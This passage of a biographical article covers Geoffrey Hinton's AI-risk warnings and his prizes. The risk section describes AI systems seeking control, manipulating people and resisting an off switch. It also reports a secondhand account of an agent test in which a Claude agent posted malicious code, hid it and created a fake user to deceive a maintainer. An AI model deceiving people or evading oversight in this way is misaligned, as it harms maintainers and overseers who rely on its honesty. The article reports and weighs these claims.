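In May 2023 he left Google, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind. He explained why at a conference that Brown covered in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but language models now seemed to him to know a thousand times as much as any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain. He also thought models had an advantage in sharing what they learn. Because copies of a model running on different machines have the same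 weights, whatever one copy learns can be passed to all the others, whereas a person who has learned quantum mechanics has to teach it to the next person slowly and painfully.

That is why Hinton expected machines to become smarter than people. He argued that they might also be dangerous because someone will let an AI system set its own subgoals, which are steps toward a larger goal, such as getting to an airport in order to reach America. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to seek it. Hinton said the system would not need robots to do so, because if it had read everything on how to manipulate people, it could get them to act for it.

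The claim about shared learning is true of how these models work. The claim about control is less certain, because it leaves open how strongly a system would pursue control and whether training could suppress the tendency. In the Nobel Prize interview, Hinton responded to the objection that people build these systems and can build them to obey. He said that programmers write only the learning procedure and the rest comes from the data, so people have about as much control as they have over a child, through rewards, punishments and good examples. He could think of only one good case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, and that took a lot of evolution to produce.

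At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second, fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. This is a single case, described secondhand in a lecture, and it falls far short of a takeover. But it is some evidence of the pattern Hinton described in 2023, in which an AI uses deception as a means to an assigned goal.

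Hinton's estimates have changed less than his tone. In December 2024 he gave a 50% chance of AI becoming smarter than people in four to 19 years, or between the end of 2028 and the end of 2043. A year earlier he had said five to 20 years, so he had only subtracted the year that had passed. He also told the Nobel Prize interviewer that he wished he had worried sooner, which amounts to retracting his 2017 advice, although nothing since then strictly refutes "very far away". By the time of the Toronto lecture, according to Field, he thought superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. The warning in the article's headline, of a high risk of takeover within three years, came from Christiano, not Hinton.

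Hinton also puts the risk to humanity at 10–20% (Shaw, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity*). Jensen Huang, the co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, called this unscientific. Huang has a point, since no model or data set produces the figure, and Hinton himself said in 2024 that "we really don't know". The figure is a personal judgement by someone who has been badly wrong about dates before. But Huang, who made his fortune selling AI chips, can't calculate a lower number either.

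Hinton's proposals have changed more than his numbers. In July 2025 he told One Decision that AI could not be stopped because it has too many good uses. An off switch would not help for long, he said, because a smarter system could talk its operators out of pressing it. He said the only hope was to make AI benevolent while people still could, as one might with a tiger cub. He thought rival countries would cooperate on that research because none wants to lose control, as the Soviet Union and the United States had cooperated to prevent nuclear war.

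In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The next month he argued in an interview for slowing AI down (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He was glad that Anthropic warned about its own technology, but he was not convinced by its argument for pressing on in case China got there first. Slowing AI down is different from stopping it, so he has not flatly contradicted himself. But a containment body would have to know what is inside other countries' data centres, and the year before he had said that was impossible.

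He has even come to think that people might have been better off never developing the technology, as he told Booth (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*. In the same interview he warned that AI could trigger a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. He said only that this could happen, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't, but this time the date is well within his five-year limit.

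## Prizes for deep learning before and after the 2018 Turing Award

The foundation's choice in January 2017 probably surprised few people in AI. According to the Honda Foundation, Hinton had been a fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, since 1998. He had been winning prizes since 2001.

| Year | Prize | Who gave it | Stated reason or purpose | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
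| 2001 | Rumelhart Prize | Cognitive scientists | Theory of human cognition | Nobody |
| 2005 | IJCAI Award for Research Excellence | AI researchers | A career of AI research | Nobody |
| 2010 | Herzberg Gold Medal | Canada's science and engineering research council | Canadian science and engineering | Nobody |
| 2014 | Frank Rosenblatt Award | The engineers' society IEEE | Computing inspired by biology or language | Nobody |
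| 2016 | James Clerk Maxwell Medal | IEEE and Scotland's national academy | Impact on electrical engineering and related fields | Nobody |
| 2017 | Frontiers of Knowledge Award | A Spanish bank's foundation | Machine learning | Nobody |
| 2019 (for 2018) | Turing Award | The main society of computer scientists | Making deep networks critical to computing | Bengio, LeCun |
| 2022 | Princess of Asturias Award | A Spanish foundation | Technical and scientific research | LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis |
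| 2024 | Nobel Prize in Physics | Sweden's academy of sciences | Discoveries that enable learning with neural networks | Hopfield |
| 2025 | Queen Elizabeth Prize | A British engineering foundation | Modern machine learning | Six others |

CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that funded Hinton's group from 2004, also lists the Killam Prize for engineering (2012), the C&C Prize from a foundation of the Japanese electronics company NEC (2016) and a Royal Medal from the Royal Society (2022). Sources differ slightly on some dates. The Honda Foundation dates the Herzberg medal to 2011 and the BBVA award to 2016.

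### Who gave the prizes

Hinton's first big prize came from cognitive science and was named after David Rumelhart, his co-author on the 1986 paper. AI researchers then honoured him in 2005, a year before he introduced his deep networks, when most of them dismissed neural networks. He also won the Herzberg medal, which is open to Canadian researchers in any science, before the ImageNet result of 2012.

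After 2012, Hinton's prizes came from a wider range of fields. Engineers gave him two prizes in three years. The BBVA Foundation covers fields from ecology to opera, but it has a separate award category for computing. The 2022 and 2024 prizes had no such category, so Hinton competed with chemists, biologists and astronomers for the first and with physicists for the second. The 2022 nomination still came from within AI. According to the Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis* (2022), Bart Selman, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, nominated the four winners. A jury drawn mostly from other sciences chose them over 46 other candidacies.

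Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had won much less by January 2017. LeCun had developed networks for reading handwriting at Bell Laboratories, and Bengio worked on learning from sequences such as speech. The Princess of Asturias Foundation lists two IEEE awards for LeCun, in 2014 and 2015. It lists nothing for Bengio before 2017, when the government of Quebec gave him its Prix Marie-Victorin. Schmidhuber, the German critic who disputes the history of backpropagation, had won the International Neural Network Society's Helmholtz Award in 2013 and the IEEE's Neural Networks Pioneer Award in 2016. LeCun had won the Pioneer Award in 2014, and Bengio won it in 2019. These were respectable prizes, but none had made its winner known outside the field.

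### Was the 2017 award early?

The foundation recognized Hinton early by the standards of prize committees, 26 months before the Turing Award and almost eight years before the Nobel.

The BBVA Foundation award preceded the Turing Award, but by other standards it came late. Google had put a deep network into Android phones in 2012, and in 2013, as CIFAR notes, it bought DNNresearch, the company that grew out of Hinton's work in Toronto. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google program built on deep networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in front of a worldwide audience. When the BBVA Foundation jury met ten months later, the importance of neural networks was already clear. The judges who gave Hinton the IJCAI award in 2005 took a bigger risk, since his methods had not yet won anything important.

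The Turing Award came later still. *Hinton Shares 2019 Turing Award for Deep Learning* (Spice, 2019) quotes Cherri Pancake, president of the society that gives the award, calling AI "one of the most talked-about topics in society". She attributed much of AI's growth to recent advances in deep learning.

### One winner, three or two

The three best-known citations differ in what they recognise. The BBVA jury singled out a person and two algorithms, backpropagation and the training method of 1999. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019) gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the Turing Award for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had made deep networks a critical part of computing. That citation emphasises the work's later effect, which no single person could plausibly have achieved. The Nobel committee honoured Hinton and the American physicist John Hopfield for "foundational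 discoveries and inventions", which returns the emphasis to the work's origins.

ACM accurately credited Hinton with having "demonstrated", together with Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, that backpropagation lets networks find their own internal representations. Three years later, the Princess of Asturias Foundation wrote that Hinton "invented" the algorithm, although he had already publicly denied inventing it. The foundation also gave the error rate of his 2012 image network as 26%, which was the runner-up's score.

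Hinton received the Nobel largely for the Boltzmann machine, which, according to ACM, he and Terrence Sejnowski invented in 1983. It is a network of on/off units in which each pattern of activity s has an energy. In the simplest case, this is E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all connected pairs, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between units i and j. The network settles into each pattern with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), the law physicists use for the states of a gas at temperature T. Learning adjusts the weights so that patterns like the training data have low energy and the network produces them often.

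Hopfield's 1982 network had already used energy in this way. It stores patterns as low-energy states and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy. The Boltzmann machine added chance and hidden units but was very slow to train, and the 1999 algorithm is a faster way to train the restricted version. So the BBVA jury and the Nobel committee honoured two stages of the same line of work, neither of which is much used today.

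The work that won Hinton the Nobel Prize in Physics used an energy function that came from physics. Ellen Moons, who chaired the Nobel committee, gave a second reason for the prize when she said, as quoted by the BBVA Foundation, that physicists now use neural networks in many areas, such as developing new materials. That is true, but a tool doesn't count as physics just because physicists use it. Hinton told *The New York Times* that the work would have better suited a Nobel Prize in computer science, if one existed.

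Sejnowski's absence is harder to explain, because up to three people can share a physics Nobel and the committee named only two. The University of Toronto's page about Hinton makes the omission worse by calling the Boltzmann machine "his invention" and not mentioning Sejnowski.

The list of winners has since grown. The QEPrize's *Professor Geoffrey Hinton* names seven people for 2025: Hinton, Hopfield, LeCun, Bengio, Fei-Fei Li, Bill Dally and Jensen Huang. Li led the creation of ImageNet, while Dally and Huang are at Nvidia, whose graphics chips did the computing. This is probably the fairest division of credit so far, because the 2012 result needed the labelled pictures and the chips as much as the algorithm. Hinton received more money from the BBVA award, which he won alone, than from his third of the million-dollar Turing Award (400,000 euros compared with about $333,000).

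### Schmidhuber's objections

Schmidhuber has objected to most of these decisions. In 2015 he criticised a review of deep learning that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had published in *Nature*, arguing that they cited one another heavily and passed over the field's founders, such as Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained multilayer networks in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s. He later went through the reasons given for the 2019 Honda Prize one at a time and named earlier work for each. This led to the 2020 exchange on Reddit in which Hinton disclaimed the invention of backpropagation. Schmidhuber did much the same with the Turing Award in 2021. In late 2024 he argued that Hopfield had received the Nobel for a kind of network that the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari had published in 1972, and Hinton for work that did not credit earlier physics.

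The replies to Schmidhuber have mostly been about him personally. Hinton wrote in 2020 that debating credit with him in public would only encourage him. LeCun told *The New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and claimed credit he did not deserve. Neither remark is evidence against his dates, which are often right.

A better reply is that a prize can reward things other than being first. The Turing Award was given for making deep networks a critical part of computing, which Ivakhnenko did not do. But this reply doesn't answer Schmidhuber's claim on his own behalf. In 1997 he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a network design that can retain information over long sequences. By 2016 Google was using it for both speech recognition and translation. In 2011 his group also won image-recognition contests with deep networks trained on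 graphics processors, a year before Hinton's team won at ImageNet. If the test is influence on computing, Schmidhuber has a good case for being included. ACM has not published its reasons for leaving him out, but one reason may be that no Turing Award has ever gone to more than three people.

Smaller prizes spread the credit more widely because they are awarded every year in a narrow field. The IEEE's Rosenblatt Award went to Hopfield in 2009, Sejnowski in 2013, Hinton in 2014, and Paul Werbos, one of the earlier inventors of backpropagation, in 2022. Amari is the winner for 2027.

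### The foundation's other choices in AI

The BBVA Foundation has honoured researchers from different schools of AI. In the 2012 edition it chose Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true (a room at 22 degrees might count as "warm" to degree 0.6). A year later it chose Marvin Minsky, a founder of symbolic AI who co-wrote *Perceptrons*, the book that Hinton's fellow students had used to argue against him. Hinton won three editions after Minsky.

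In the 2019 edition, the award went to Isabelle Guyon, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vladimir Vapnik. Cyber Valley's *Bernhard Schölkopf receives Frontiers of Knowledge Award* says that Vapnik and Guyon developed the support vector machine and that Schölkopf extended its range. In the early 1990s, all three had worked at Bell Laboratories, where LeCun was also working on his networks.

Support vector machines learn from examples, as neural networks do, but by a different method. In the two-class case, each example x has a label y, either +1 or −1. The program looks for the boundary w·x + b = 0 that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The gap is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the program minimizes ‖w‖ while keeping y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example. If the classes overlap, it allows some violations but applies a penalty for them. For curved boundaries it uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar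 two examples are.

This problem has no local minima to get stuck in, so the program can always find the best boundary. Hinton's opponents had wanted that guarantee, and backpropagation could not give it. For about a decade, many researchers considered it a good reason to prefer Vapnik's method. The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the kernel, and often the features, whereas a deep network learns its own features. By the time the foundation honoured the method, deep networks had overtaken it on images and speech.

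Judea Pearl, who won in the 2021 edition, has a different objection to learning from data alone. He also developed networks, but each connection in them represents a dependence between two named things, such as a disease and a symptom. He then worked out how to use them to reason about causes. A storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, so P(storm | low reading) is high. Forcing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is the ordinary chance of a storm. A program that only learns which things occur together cannot tell these two probabilities apart without further assumptions. Pearl has dismissed the achievements of deep learning as curve fitting. Guyon and Schölkopf worked on the same problem, and Cyber Valley reports that Schölkopf used a causal model to separate the signals of distant planets from the noise of a space telescope.

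The foundation's next award for deep learning was in biomedicine. The 2022 prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and to David Baker, whose laboratory had built a similar program. The 2023 computing award went to Takeo Kanade for computer vision and robotics. The 2024 winners were Anil Jain, who works on recognising fingerprints and faces, and Michael Jordan, a former student of Rumelhart's who moved towards statistics. The 2025 award went outside AI, to Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed the encryption standard used in most electronic devices.

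LeCun and Bengio are not on the list. Hinton is still the only person to have won the computing award for deep neural networks.

### What the Nobel count shows

On 8 October 2024, the day Hinton won his Nobel Prize, the BBVA Foundation announced that 27 of its laureates had gone on to win one. Three more of its laureates, Baker, Hassabis and Jumper, won the chemistry prize the next day. The economist Daron Acemoglu won a few days later, and another three laureates won in 2025. The BBVA Foundation's *The Frontiers of Knowledge Awards return to Bilbao* (2026) gives the total as 34 and calls it "an external indicator of the excellence" of the awards. Brown (2026) then reported in *Two U.S. professors win Nobel prize in economics* that Michael Woodford had shared the 2026 economics prize, which brings the total to at least 35.

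Two of those 35, the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, are doubtful inclusions because the foundation gave its award to the poverty research laboratory they had helped to found, not to them personally. The foundation has honoured 227 people and eight organisations in 18 editions. Without Banerjee and Duflo, 33 of those people, or about one in seven, have gone on to win a Nobel.

That understates the juries' record, since there is no Nobel Prize for composers or ecologists. In the economics category, 12 of the 30 winners have gone on to win the Nobel, including seven of the 14 from the first ten editions.

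But the juries choose people who are already eminent, often after other juries have done so. James Allison won a Lasker Award, a leading American prize in medicine, in 2015. The foundation honoured him in early 2018, and he won the Nobel that October. The two sets of judges aren't fully separate either. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, chaired the jury that chose Woodford, according to Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Jordi Galí receives the BBVA Foundation Frontiers of Knowledge Award*, and the Swedish academy invites past laureates, among others, to nominate candidates. A test of the foundation's foresight would compare its winners with equally famous scientists it passed over, which the raw count doesn't do.

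The Turing Award is a better yardstick for Hinton's category than the Nobel. Of the 26 people who have won the foundation's computing award, 11 had already won the Turing Award. Minsky received the two awards 44 years apart. Of the other 15, only Hinton has won the Turing Award since.
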